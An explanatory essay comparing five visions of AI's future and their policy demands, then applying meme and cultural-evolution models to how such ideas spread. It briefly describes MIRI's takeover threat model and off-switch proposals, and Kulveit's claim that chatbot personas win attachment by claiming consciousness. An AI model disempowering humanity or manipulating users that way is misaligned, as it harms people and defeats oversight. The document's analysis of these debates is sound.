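# How Rival Visions of the AI Future Compete and Shape Technology Policy

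## The rival visions of AI and what each asks of government

People who argue over how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) usually disagree first about what the technology will become, and each vision of its future requires different things of government. Two of these visions came into conflict in Washington in the summer of 2026. In a June executive order, the Trump administration credited light regulation for American success in AI but also asked companies to let federal agencies examine their most advanced models before release. By late July, executives at Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, were warning officials that Chinese firms were catching up, while 1,324 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking for international work on ways to slow, or "pace", the most advanced development. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, described the episode in an essay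 for the Internet Governance Project (2026) as a collision between two incompatible stories that many of the same players want to believe at once.

### Meme, narrative, frame and imaginary

Scholars of public debate use several easily confused terms for ideas of this kind. A *meme* is an idea, phrase or story that people copy from one another; internet jokes are only one kind. A *narrative* is a story with actors, causes and an implied remedy that people use to make sense of an issue. A *frame* is the aspect of an issue that a message emphasizes, such as ethics, economic growth or national competition. A *sociotechnical imaginary* is a broader, shared picture of a desirable or feared future that people build around a technology and that institutions sustain. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and the state, defined such imaginaries in 2015 as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized,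 and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) extends her definition to futures that people dread.

The contest with China shows how memes, narratives, frames and imaginaries differ. "We must beat China" is a meme because anyone can repeat it without having thought about chips or export rules. The narrative behind it is that two rival states are racing for a prize that goes to whoever arrives first, so the United States must speed up at home and obstruct its adversary. A senator who opposes a safety bill on the grounds that it would give China the lead is using a frame, and a colleague could present the same bill as consumer protection. The vision becomes an imaginary once subsidies, export controls and national strategies all take American leadership as their purpose, so that even officials who never use the slogan work towards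 it.

### The five visions

Five visions account for most of the argument over AI policy. In the catastrophic-risk vision, advanced AI may escape human control or cause disaster on a very large scale, so governments must limit or slow its development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the question for more than two decades, makes this case in *The Problem* (2025). In the acceleration vision, faster development is the main route to human welfare, and restraint is the greater danger. Its best-known text is venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023).

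In the present-harms vision, policy should address harms that AI systems and their owners already cause, such as bias, surveillance and job loss. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres wrote one of its central texts in 2024, which Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The race vision treats AI as a contest between states, chiefly the United States and China, that one side must win. The White House put this view into official language in January 2025 with the executive order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The normal-technology vision takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity and the internet did, and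 think governments can manage it by familiar means.

| Vision | What AI is | What will happen | Who is in charge of events | What government should do | Representative text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | A future agent more capable than people, with goals of its own | Human extinction, unless states intervene in time | Competing developers now; later the AI itself | Agree with other states to halt dangerous development, and build the means to enforce a halt | *The Problem*, MIRI (2025) |
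| Acceleration | A multiplier of human intelligence | Growth and abundance, unless fear and regulation prevent them | Entrepreneurs and markets | Keep out of the way | *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) |
| Present harms | A set of products that companies build for their own ends | Existing inequalities harden | Companies and their funders, unless affected people organise | Protect rights, hold companies to account, refuse harmful systems | *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres (2024) |
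| Race | A source of national power | One state leads and the other falls behind | Rival governments | Remove obstacles at home and hold back the adversary | *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, White House (2025) |
| Normal technology | A tool, comparable to electricity | Large changes, spread over decades | People, firms and institutions | Regulate risky uses and make society more resilient | *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) |

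MIRI argues that developers are trying to build systems that pursue goals because such systems are useful. A system that surpassed human intelligence would probably pursue goals that do not match human welfare, and keeping people alive is unlikely to be the most efficient way of reaching them. MIRI concludes that such a system would remove or disempower humanity, on purpose or as a side effect. Its proposed remedy is an "off-switch", which its *Briefing on Extinction Risk* (2024) describes as identifying the relevant parties, tracking the hardware, confining advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and settling in advance who can order a shutdown. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that an off-switch would not shut down all AI development but would let governments restrict frontier development if they found the will.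 *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would also leave current, safe applications in use. Even with these limits, the proposals would require broader powers than any existing regulator has.

Andreessen argues that everything good follows from growth, and that technology is its only unlimited source. Jones (2023) reports that his manifesto describes AI as a "philosopher's stone" able to cure illnesses and stop pandemics, and Fortune (2023) highlights its promise of a world in which physical goods are as cheap as pencils. Because he expects such benefits, Andreessen considers it immoral to hold AI back. Business Insider's *Slowing down on AI will cause preventable deaths* (2023) quotes his claim that deaths a missing AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". Ethan Zuckerman, writing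 in Prospect, notes that Andreessen's wide set of opponents includes trust and safety, tech ethics and risk management. The argument about preventable deaths is strongest for particular uses of AI, such as developing a drug that would otherwise arrive a year late. It is weak as a case against oversight in general, because careless deployment in medicine also kills people, and the manifesto does not count those deaths.

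The present-harms camp is concerned with who bears the burdens of AI and who makes decisions about it. According to TIME, DAIR investigates the industry's dependence on poorly paid, precarious workers, many of them in poorer countries. The camp also examines the beliefs of people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with human-level ability across most tasks. Gebru and Torres trace that ambition to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century and argue that talk of safety and of benefiting humanity helps companies evade accountability. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for the philosophies involved, which range from transhumanism to effective altruism and longtermism. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they conclude that developers should build systems with a well-defined scope instead. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*,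 questions whether the label is informative about a loosely connected group of beliefs. The case for paying data workers a decent wage does not depend on the argument about eugenics.

Describing AI as a race between countries leaves less room for private choice than Andreessen's vision does. The 2025 order commits the United States to "act decisively to retain global leadership in artificial intelligence". In such a race, national systems compete and firms are their instruments. Oldenburg and Papyshev find a related outlook in Russia, where policy aims to avoid dependence on Western platforms, and in China, where AI serves national development plans.

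Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on the delay between a laboratory result and its effects on the economy. Researchers invent a method, developers turn it into products, people and firms adopt them, and organisations then change how they work, with limits on speed at every stage. Electric power barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because the gains came only when factory owners redesigned their plants around production lines. Where mistakes can do serious harm, AI adoption has been slow for good reason. The health-software company Epic had a sepsis-prediction tool that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals; one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of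 American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are too old to establish how fast AI is spreading in 2026, though the argument about organisations does not depend on them.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) favours resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over restrictions on what companies may release. Nuclear controls could target a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. The paper argues that AI has no such bottleneck, since the core techniques are common knowledge and rivals can match the best models within months. If restriction delays a threat by only a few months, it argues, governments should focus on defences that work wherever the threat comes from, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing the security of hospitals and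 power grids. It acknowledges that this requires patient legislation and cooperation between agencies, which the US federal government has not been good at.

### How scholars have sorted the camps

Oldenburg and Papyshev made the closest comparison of founding texts. They took one manifesto-style document from each of three camps: *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto and DAIR's 2022 statement of research philosophy. They compared the future society the writers want or fear, the groups and values they favour, the role they give science and technology, and how far they think human choice can still alter events.

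MIRI puts survival first, Andreessen puts growth first, and DAIR wants justice for marginalised communities. MIRI faults the laboratories for failing to take the danger seriously, whereas Andreessen admires the builders and sees regulators as an obstacle. DAIR wants affected communities to take part in research, from the choice of problem to publication, and to be paid for it. MIRI expects AI to take over scientific discovery, with people no longer in control. Andreessen believes more technology can solve any material problem. DAIR denies that technology is neutral and defends the decision not to build. Oldenburg and Papyshev call DAIR the only one of the three camps that centres on refusal, but this is hard to reconcile with MIRI's public appeals, such as *Take Action*, which says the "obvious response" to the danger is not to build such systems.

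Oldenburg and Papyshev's main argument is that all three camps are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy and so narrows the choices that seem open. This is partly right, since all three texts leave little room for muddling through. But "this will happen unless we act" is also the form of any ordinary warning, which appeals to human choice. Whether it narrows debate unfairly depends on whether the forecast is right, and a comparison of texts cannot establish that. Oldenburg and Papyshev favour a pragmatic alternative in which governments observe what AI does, run pilot schemes and revise their rules as they learn. They acknowledge, but do not resolve, the objection that some catastrophes may permit no second attempt. MIRI's scenario would give governments no chance to learn from failure as nuclear regulators could after Three Mile Island and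 Fukushima.

Three documents are also a narrow base. DAIR's concerns how to do research more than how to make law, and the comparison includes no text for either the race vision or the normal-technology vision. More important, a manifesto shows what its author wants, but not what legislators did with it. Oldenburg and Papyshev see resemblances between the three outlooks and policy. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk in advance. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the amount of computation, 10²⁶ operations, as a trigger for oversight, on the assumption that scale brings danger. But they say they cannot tell whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other channel, and that finding out would require interviews with those involved. A law may resemble a manifesto because its drafters had read the manifesto, or because the writers of both were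 responding to the same events. An earlier study they cite, Onur Bakiner's analysis of 302 responses to the draft AI Act, is closer to lawmaking, but it also records what groups asked for rather than what influenced legislators.

Mueller's essay for the Internet Governance Project divides the field differently, into three stories. In the danger story, AI may slip out of control and the world must act together to restrain it. In the race story, America must beat China. In the market story, AI is one more product of a global digital economy, subject to costs, competition and customers. This scheme explains the 2026 quarrels in Washington better than a comparison of manifestos does, because it treats the race as a separate story. However, it leaves out the present-harms camp and folds most of Andreessen's programme into the race. Mueller also argues for the market story, which he presents as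 the one based on real developments rather than hopes and fears. That description is too generous, because he is also forecasting when he holds that markets will discipline AI well enough and that American and Chinese firms will go on benefiting from each other's technology.

Mueller's market-based account is similar, but not identical, to Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology vision. Mueller stresses open trade and the ties between the American and Chinese industries. Narayanan and Kapoor give public institutions a larger role and want new rules wherever AI is used in decisions with serious consequences.

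### Which visions can stand together

The sharpest conflict is between the view of AI as a catastrophic risk and the view of AI as a race. MIRI holds that humanity must stop treating AI as a domain for international rivalry in order to survive. A government that believes it is in a race will see safety rules as a handicap. Mueller finds it incoherent for Anthropic to support an international effort to pace AI while also wanting to deny advanced chips to China, whose cooperation that effort would need. "Incoherent" may be too strong, since states have bargained over weapons with rivals they were trying to outbuild, but the two aims do conflict whenever caution causes delay.

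Acceleration and the race go together more easily, and the 2025 order draws on both. They conflict over the role of government, because accelerationists want it out of the market, while a race requires it to decide who may buy chips and perhaps which models may go abroad. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, published an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. More than 100 companies signed it. They appealed to American technological leadership, which others cite to defend export controls. People can therefore agree that there is a race and still disagree widely about policy.

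People who focus on AI's present harms disagree about whether that focus is compatible with concern about catastrophe. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously and accepts that the two kinds of work could in theory inform each other. But it rejects weighing them by the expected number of lives saved. If a trillion people might live in the future, a measure that lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves ten billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people alive today. No present violation of rights can compete with that, so AlgorithmWatch argues that under this method one concern will always override the other.

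The objection works well against longtermism, the doctrine that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. It has less force against MIRI, which claims that building superintelligence would by default cause extinction. If that is true, people alive today are in danger, and there is reason to care even without counting future generations. Loi and colleagues also object that probabilities for an unprecedented event are personal judgements, not observed frequencies, and this objection still applies. They add that distant risks suit technology companies because such risks threaten no current business model. That criticism fits corporate grants for safety research better than a demand that the companies stop.

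Gebru and Torres would group the catastrophists and the accelerationists together, and Torres has called their visions of the future "more or less identical". That may be fair about the distant future, since members of both camps expect superhuman AI and many hope for vast benefits if it goes well. But the grouping is little help to a legislator, because one camp asks for an international halt and the other asks for no restraint.

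The normal-technology vision is the easiest to accept in part. In September 2025, the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* warned against seeking a middle position between the original essay and *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence. The two rest on different accounts of cause and effect, so a mixture risks contradicting itself. But *AI as Normal Technology* also says that its economic and safety arguments are largely independent, so a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other. The journalist Derek Thompson does this. He agrees that AI will change the labour market slowly, but thinks its dangers are abnormal enough to justify extraordinary restrictions. These positions are compatible because economic change has to wait for firms to reorganise, whereas attackers can act without waiting. The risk of misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders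 gain more from a new capability. The blogger oliviahelens divides the essay at much the same point in *AI is Not Normal Technology*.

Other readers have used the word "normal" to argue for stronger regulation. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali recommends regulating the firms that supply computing power as American legislators once regulated the railroads, by banning discrimination between customers and, if necessary, forcing firms to separate their businesses. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic intervention does not extend to laws on deepfakes, labour displacement or environmental damage. The reviewer also expects their essay's title to become a catchphrase and to be misread. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been more exact, but they kept "normal" to contrast their view with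 the belief that superintelligence is coming.

Many people and institutions hold parts of several visions. Britain's AI Security Institute, as Oldenburg and Papyshev observe, studies loss of control over advanced models alongside misuse and bias. People who disagree about whether AI is a normal technology also support some of the same measures, including transparency requirements, independent audits and legal protection for safety researchers. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were still waiting for concrete federal action on any of them.

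## Why some ideas are repeated more than others

Most people who talk about AI have never read the texts behind the five visions. They repeat phrases and stories they heard from someone else, some far more often than others. In evolutionary accounts of culture, this difference comes from what happens to ideas as people pass them on, and an idea can become common without being true.

### Variation, selection and copying

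The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) and modelled the concept on the gene. His examples include tunes, catchphrases, fashions and ways of making pots. Gil-White (2008) lists inheritance, mutation and selection as the three requirements for this kind of evolution. Suppose someone hears on a podcast that AI is like nuclear weapons and tells a friend (inheritance). The friend retells it as "worse than nuclear weapons" (mutation), and people pass on the second version more often than the first (selection). The psychologist Susan Blackmore, who defends the theory, accepts in *Gene and Meme* that variation need not be random in every evolving system, so the account also covers slogans that campaigners write on purpose.

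One version of a phrase can replace another without anyone preferring it. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but nearly everyone now sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins suggests that the hissing "s" and sharp "k" of "sake" carry across a crowded room. A child who doesn't know the words hears the wrong version more clearly, even if most of the room is singing the right one, and sings it next time.

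Dawkins names three qualities of a successful meme: its copies last, are numerous, and are accurate. He thinks the number of copies matters much more than how long each one lasts. He admits his case is weaker on accuracy, because people usually change a theory when they pass it on, as he had done with other biologists' ideas.

Ideas also spread in bundles, often called *memeplexes*. Dawkins's example is belief in God and the threat of hellfire. The threat frightens people into religious observance, which helps the belief survive, and the belief makes the threat credible. He doubts that priests were clever enough to design this. He counts two ideas as separate memes, which can then form a bundle, if some people believe the first without the second and others believe the second without the first. Derek Thompson accepts the economics of the normal-technology vision but not its view of the dangers.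 To show that the vision is a bundle by Dawkins's test, we would also need people who accept its view of the dangers but not its economics.

### What people copy, and from whom

Dawkins attributed the success of religious ideas to their "great psychological appeal", which is vague. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson were more exact in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), which helped develop the mathematical models used to study cultural change. They started from what researchers call *transmission biases*, the ways people depart from copying at random. "Bias" here is a statistical term and doesn't imply prejudice.

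A content bias is a tendency to favour certain kinds of information, whoever it comes from. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives information about social relationships and emotionally striking material as examples. Andreessen's claim that preventable deaths are "a form of murder" should therefore spread further than an estimate of what AI adds to productivity. A prestige bias is a tendency to copy particular individuals, such as politicians or celebrities. Alex Mesoudi's modelling tutorial *Model 4* calls content bias direct and prestige bias indirect, because under prestige bias the learner chooses a person and adopts that person's ideas as a result. A famous scientist's opinion on AI can spread this way among people who cannot check it.

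Conformity, in the narrow sense used here, means being more likely to adopt the majority view than someone who copies a person at random. Suppose 60% of the staff in an office believe that superhuman AI will arrive within five years. A newcomer who adopts the view of one randomly chosen colleague has a 60% chance of joining the majority. A conformist newcomer has a higher chance, say 75%. Conformity tends to keep groups internally alike and different from one another, so an AI laboratory and a sociology department could each hold a stable consensus that the other finds strange.

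### The replicator rule

The *replicator rule* describes selection among competing ideas in its simplest form:

next share = present share × (fitness ÷ average fitness)

An idea's share is the proportion of people who hold it. Its fitness is how often people repeat and keep it compared with its rivals. An idea's share grows when its fitness is above the average for all the competing ideas, weighted by their shares, and shrinks when it is below.

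Suppose 1% of a population holds idea A, everyone else holds idea B, and people repeat A 1.2 times as often as B. If B's fitness is 1, the average fitness is 0.01 × 1.2 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.002. After one round, A's share is 0.01 × 1.2 ÷ 1.002, or just under 1.2%. The ratio of A's holders to B's starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, so the two groups are equal in size when 1.2ⁿ = 99, or after about 25.2 rounds. A has about 6% of the population after ten rounds, 28% after twenty, 49% after twenty-five and 94% after forty.

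A's advantage is the same in every round, but an observer would see almost no change for ten rounds and then what looks like a sudden breakthrough. Small differences in fitness also have a large effect. With an advantage of 1.05 instead of 1.2, A would need about 94 rounds to reach half the population. A round can be any length under this rule, so 25 rounds could take about six months if each lasts a week, or half a century if each is a two-year term of Congress.

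The rule leaves out most of what makes politics complicated. It assumes that fitness stays constant, but conformity makes an idea harder to spread while it is rare. If being rare cuts A's rate of repetition by a quarter, its fitness falls from 1.2 to 0.9 and it dies out, although it would have won had it started from a larger share. The rule also assumes that everyone mixes with everyone else, that nobody invents a third idea, and that each person holds only one idea at a time, whereas many people hold parts of several visions of AI. It ignores limits on attention and differences in position, so a senator who chairs a committee counts no more than anyone else. Most importantly, it takes fitness as given and does not explain why people repeat A more often.

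### The belief in AI succession

Jan Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025) tries to explain why one belief might spread whether or not it is true. Successionism is the view that AI will replace humanity and that this is desirable, heroic or at least inevitable. It overlaps with the acceleration vision, but most arguments for faster development promise benefits to people, while a successionist can accept a future without people. Kulveit considers the belief "false and dangerous", but mostly sets that judgment aside in the essay.

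His answer is that it relieves discomfort. He draws on *predictive processing*, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. A conflict between two of a person's own beliefs also produces error, and people experience it as cognitive dissonance. A story that removes the conflict is attractive for that reason alone. Kulveit lists five tensions, which he expects to be strongest among people close to AI development:

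- Most people who work on making AI more capable know the basic argument that humans might not stay in control of much more powerful minds. They build such systems anyway, and almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story.
- Even without a catastrophe, AI may make human skill and achievement seem irrelevant, and the prospect causes a kind of grief in advance.
- Extinction is dreadful to think about, so people have a motive to play it down or see it in a better light.
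- People want to be on the winning side, which encourages them to welcome whatever looks inevitable.
- For several centuries technology has generally made life better, and the habit of trusting progress clashes with warnings about AI.

A story that relieved all of these would have to meet three constraints: working on AI makes you a hero, you are on the right side of history, and the future will be good. Kulveit says successionism is less common than other justifications, such as "it's better if the good guys develop AGI" or the belief that the risk is low. Successionism is unusual because its supporters accept that AI may replace humanity and call that a good outcome, so they don't need to deny the danger.

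Kulveit expects people to assemble such a story from older ideas. Some make humanity seem less valuable by dwelling on human cruelty or collective guilt for the treatment of nature. Others raise the standing of AI. People who grew up admiring civil-rights leaders may hesitate to defend humanity if someone calls that "speciesist", and the roboticist Hans Moravec described future machines as our "mind children", suggesting that they are natural heirs. Stories of inevitable progress make replacement seem like destiny. Kulveit also includes the celebration of power and speed, which he traces to Nietzsche and the Italian Futurists and finds in Andreessen's manifesto.

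The manifesto is an awkward example because, in the passage Kulveit quotes, Andreessen says that people will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology", which is close to the opposite of succession. Successionists could use an idea even if it leads nobody to their conclusion, and listing ideas that could support succession does not show that anyone has combined them.

Kulveit also argues that AI systems have become carriers of ideas, since chatbots can express beliefs and pass them on to users. He says that without moderation, the chatbot characters that persist are those that win people's attachment or protection, often by claiming to be conscious. Developers, in contrast, want assistants that seem harmless, and often instruct them to deny consciousness. He expects these opposing pressures to produce mild versions of successionist ideas, such as talk of partnership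 between humans and AI or of the moral claims of machines, but he says the overall effect is unclear. Experiments on AI persuasion are relevant to part of this argument, but Kulveit offers no measurements of his own. Kulveit thanks two versions of Claude and one of Gemini for feedback on the essay, so AI systems had some part in shaping it.

The essay's main weakness is that it does not count successionists or measure anyone's discomfort, but researchers could test its explanation. If relief drives the belief, the belief should be more common among people who build advanced AI than among equally knowledgeable outsiders, and it should grow as the systems improve. Even if surveys found this pattern, they would have to rule out the possibility that people who already liked the idea of succession chose to work in AI. One reader of the essay thought that most successionists simply trust progress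 and never feel the fear or sadness that Kulveit describes. Another defended developing powerful AI as the best way to ensure that some intelligence survives, and pointed out that he did not work in AI and so lacked the supposed temptation.

### The same test for the other visions

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety. He called Kulveit's essay a new weapon in the contest between the two camps, more sophisticated than describing people who worry about AI as neurotic. Kulveit replied that he had "somewhat overlapping concerns about the doom memeplex" and some notes for a post about it.

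The catastrophic-risk vision does offer comforts. The LessWrong note recommending Kulveit's essay raises the possibility that a very high estimate of the chance of doom is a comfortable belief. Further bad news hardly hurts someone who already expects the worst, and a person who fights for a nearly lost cause can act with dignity without feeling responsible for the outcome. A commenter cited the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that part of the appeal is the feeling of knowing an enormously important secret. Believers also have a reason to spread the vision, since anyone who expects extinction has a duty to warn others. As with Dawkins's hell fire, fear makes the message hard to ignore.

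But this vision fits Kulveit's three constraints poorly. Someone who sounds the alarm may be a hero, but nothing in the vision implies that history is on their side or that the future will be good. If the vision spreads for reasons unrelated to its truth, alarm and a sense of duty probably contribute more than relief.

The acceleration vision satisfies all three constraints almost perfectly. In this vision, builders save lives, progress is on their side, and abundance lies ahead. It also serves the financial interests of anyone who owns shares in an AI company. The trust in progress behind it is comforting, but it also seems to have good evidence behind it, because Kulveit himself calls it a "broadly successful heuristic".

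The other visions also serve the people who hold them. The race vision makes building AI a patriotic duty, which settles builders' doubts about as well as successionism does. The normal-technology vision relieves much of the dread by denying that superhuman AI is close, and the present-harms vision lets critics treat talk of extinction as a distraction spread by companies. Since every camp can explain its opponents' beliefs by what those beliefs do for them, such explanations cannot show which camp is right.

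### Comfort and truth

One commenter objected more generally that if discomfort explains belief in succession, it could explain almost any belief, including belief in AI risk. He said people apply the explanation only to views they have already decided are false. He thought most people reach their views on succession largely by reasoning about value and consciousness. Another commenter complained that almost everyone who takes up memetics wants a scientific reason why their opponents are wrong.

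Kulveit answered that he does not explain all beliefs this way. People learn to stop at red lights, for example, because the rule is useful. He argued that successionism does not help anyone predict events or cooperate, and that almost no philosophers endorse it, so its spread needs another explanation. He guessed that careful reasoning accounts for only a small part of its spread. This narrows the claim but does not fully answer the charge, because the two sides disagree about whether the arguments for succession are good.

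The origin of a belief affects how far to trust the people who hold it. If employees of an AI company would call the risk low whatever the facts were, their opinion is weak evidence. The same goes for a campaigner whose career depends on the risk being high. Neither motive weakens an argument that others can check for themselves. Ngo advised answering the arguments for succession first and discussing their psychology afterwards. Kulveit put a short list of counter-arguments in an appendix. One reader turned them into slogans, such as "You can't take AI replacement back", but regretted making ammunition for the debate after reading Ngo's comment.

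### Copying and rebuilding

The anthropologist Dan Sperber raised the more basic objection that genes produce exact copies, while people usually work out an idea afresh from a few clues. In *An Objection to the Memetic Approach to Culture* (2000), he argued that one item can cause a very similar one without passing on its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007, revised 2023) illustrates this with cooking. Tasting a sponge cake prompts someone to bake a similar one at home, but she uses a recipe she already knew.

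Sperber calls the stable results of such rebuilding *attractors*. They can arise from shared habits of thought or from circumstances, such as a common engineering problem that has only a few workable solutions. *The Trouble with Memes* goes further and argues that culture is rarely transmitted accurately.

People can arrive at some ideas about AI independently, but they have to copy others. Everyone who uses the acronym TESCREAL must have copied it, directly or indirectly, from Gebru and Torres. But people can pick up the fear of a machine that turns on its makers from films and old stories without having heard of MIRI, and that fear would probably survive if MIRI closed. Counting how often people mention an idea therefore does not show how much influence its best-known advocates have had. Tracing a law back to a manifesto is harder still, because people often take an idea from several sources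 at once.

Defenders of the evolutionary approach have several replies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Dennett accepts close resemblance in place of strict copying. *Replicate after Reading* grants Sperber's main points but maintains that some explanations still need the idea of cultural replication. Henrich and Boyd (2002) replied mathematically, finding plausible conditions under which useful changes can accumulate even when learners receive incomplete information and infer the rest. In an earlier model, they showed how conformity can help. If each learner makes mistakes but leans towards what most people seem to believe, the mistakes partly cancel out, and a common belief stays common.

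According to Scott-Phillips, both schools now agree that people reconstruct culture but differ over how much this matters. Sperber's followers think every causal explanation must include reconstruction, while most other researchers leave it out of their models for simplicity. Memetics has done less well as a separate science. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists it among the attempts that failed to produce a meaningful research programme. Aunger, who thinks the concept worth saving, blames definitions so broad that they left the field "empirically moribund". Gil-White suspects that competition among definitions is itself memetic and favours catchy ones over useful ones. Dawkins himself, in notes to the 1989 edition of The Selfish Gene, called his designs on human culture "modest almost to vanishing point" and said he was unsure whether culture could support Darwinian evolution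 at all.

### Fitness and success

The evolutionary account can also become circular. If the fittest ideas are defined as the ones people repeat most, then saying that an idea spread because it was fit only means that it spread. Dawkins proposed estimating the survival value of a scientific idea by counting references to it in journals, and that of a tune by counting the people who whistle it in the street. These counts show how widely an idea or tune has spread, but not why.

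The solution is to name the cause in advance and test it. Dawkins suggested such a test for his theory about the hissing "s", in which a few people would start singing "God saves our gracious Queen" and see whether others picked it up. Transmission biases are better supported, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experimental evidence for them. Researchers also distinguish between learning something and keeping it. A home cook may learn dozens of recipes but keep using only a few, and many people may similarly try out a phrase about AI without making it part of how they think.

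Even good measurements of appeal would not account for power. The biologist Richard Lewontin and the historian Joseph Fracchia argued in 1999 that evolutionary models leave out the social power and particular history that do most to explain cultural change. In the case of the race vision, after the White House wrote American leadership into an executive order in January 2025, officials had reason to repeat the phrase whether or not they found it persuasive, and so did companies seeking contracts. Under the replicator rule, all of this repetition would count as high fitness. To learn how much of it came from the idea's own appeal, a researcher would have to compare audiences who stood to gain by repeating the idea with audiences who did not.

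## How ideas compete for limited attention

One idea can become far more common than others that are just as appealing, even without help from powerful people. People can read only so many posts in a day, and newspapers and legislatures can take up only so many issues, so ideas compete for limited attention. In mathematical models, this competition makes a few ideas hugely popular even when no idea is inherently more likely to spread than another.

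### A model of a crowded feed

*Competition among memes in a world with limited attention* (Weng, Flammini and colleagues, 2012) compares results from a simulated social network with Twitter. According to The Journalist's Resource, the Twitter data covered October 2010 to January 2011 and included some 120 million retweets, or reposts, and 12.5 million users. The researchers treated each hashtag, a label users attach to posts, as a separate meme, which gave them about 1.3 million memes.

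Every simulated user has a screen, which shows recent posts from the accounts they follow, and a memory of the memes they have posted themselves. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Coevolution spreading in complex networks*, describe what a user does at each turn:

1. With a fixed probability, the user makes up a new meme and posts it.
2. Otherwise, the user scans the screen and either reposts a meme from it or returns to one from memory.
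3. In both cases the post appears on the followers' screens and enters the user's own memory.
4. Old posts disappear after a set time.

The memory gives users lasting interests, because they may return to subjects they have posted about. The time limit represents attention. If posts disappear quickly, a meme has little time to reach someone who will repeat it, and competition is intense. If posts stay longer, users can attend to more memes at once.

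In the model by Weng and colleagues, no meme is better than any other, yet a few spread widely while most die out, much as on Twitter. The simulation no longer fitted the data when the researchers left out either limited attention or a realistic network of followers, according to the Indiana University press release *Whether tweets live or die depends more on network, competition for attention* (2012). That title claims more than the simulation could establish. The researchers showed that the overall pattern can arise without differences in appeal, but not that such differences are absent on Twitter or that a message's content has no effect on its success.

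### Equal ideas, unequal results

*Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity* (Gleeson, Ward and colleagues, 2013) simplifies the model enough to solve it with equations. Each screen holds only one meme. At every step, a randomly chosen user either invents a meme or reposts the one on their screen. The post then replaces the meme on each follower's screen.

They began with two memes, red and blue, on a network where most screens are still empty. If *r* is the share of screens showing red, *b* the share showing blue, and *z* the number of followers each user has, then on average

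growth of red = *z* × *r* × (1 − *r*) − *z* × *b* × *r*

The first term counts the screens that red posts take over, and the second counts the red screens that blue posts wipe out. If red has 30% of screens and blue has 10%, red gains 0.21*z* and loses 0.03*z*, so it spreads quickly, like a new disease. If red has 30% and blue has the other 70%, red both gains and loses 0.21*z*, so on average it stops growing. From then on, chance moves the shares up and down until one meme disappears.

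The same balance holds with many memes on a full network. As long as new memes are rarely invented, each copy of a meme produces one more copy on average before another meme overwrites it. Mathematicians call such a process *critical*, and a meme's fate in it depends on luck. If the average were below one, every meme would soon die out, and if it were above one, some would grow explosively.

A simple version of this process shows how unequal the results can be. Suppose each post causes one repost on average, and the number varies according to the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting independent chance events. Then 37% of posts cause no reposts, another 37% cause one, 18% cause two, and the rest cause more. Each repost can cause further reposts with the same probabilities. The middle row of the table shows the final outcome, counting the original post as a copy. The other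 rows show the outcome if the average is slightly lower or higher and the audience is unlimited.

| Average reposts per post | Never copied | Reaches 100 copies | Reaches 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 41% | 1.7% | Practically never |
| 1.0 | 37% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 1.1 | 33% | 19% | 18% |

In the critical case, where each copy of a post is reposted once on average, about 370 out of 1,000 equally good posts get no reposts and about eight reach 10,000 copies. The chance of reaching *n* copies is roughly 0.8 divided by the square root of *n*, so reaching 100 times as many copies is only ten times as rare. Gleeson and colleagues cite similarly lopsided patterns in the popularity of baby names, Facebook apps and YouTube videos.

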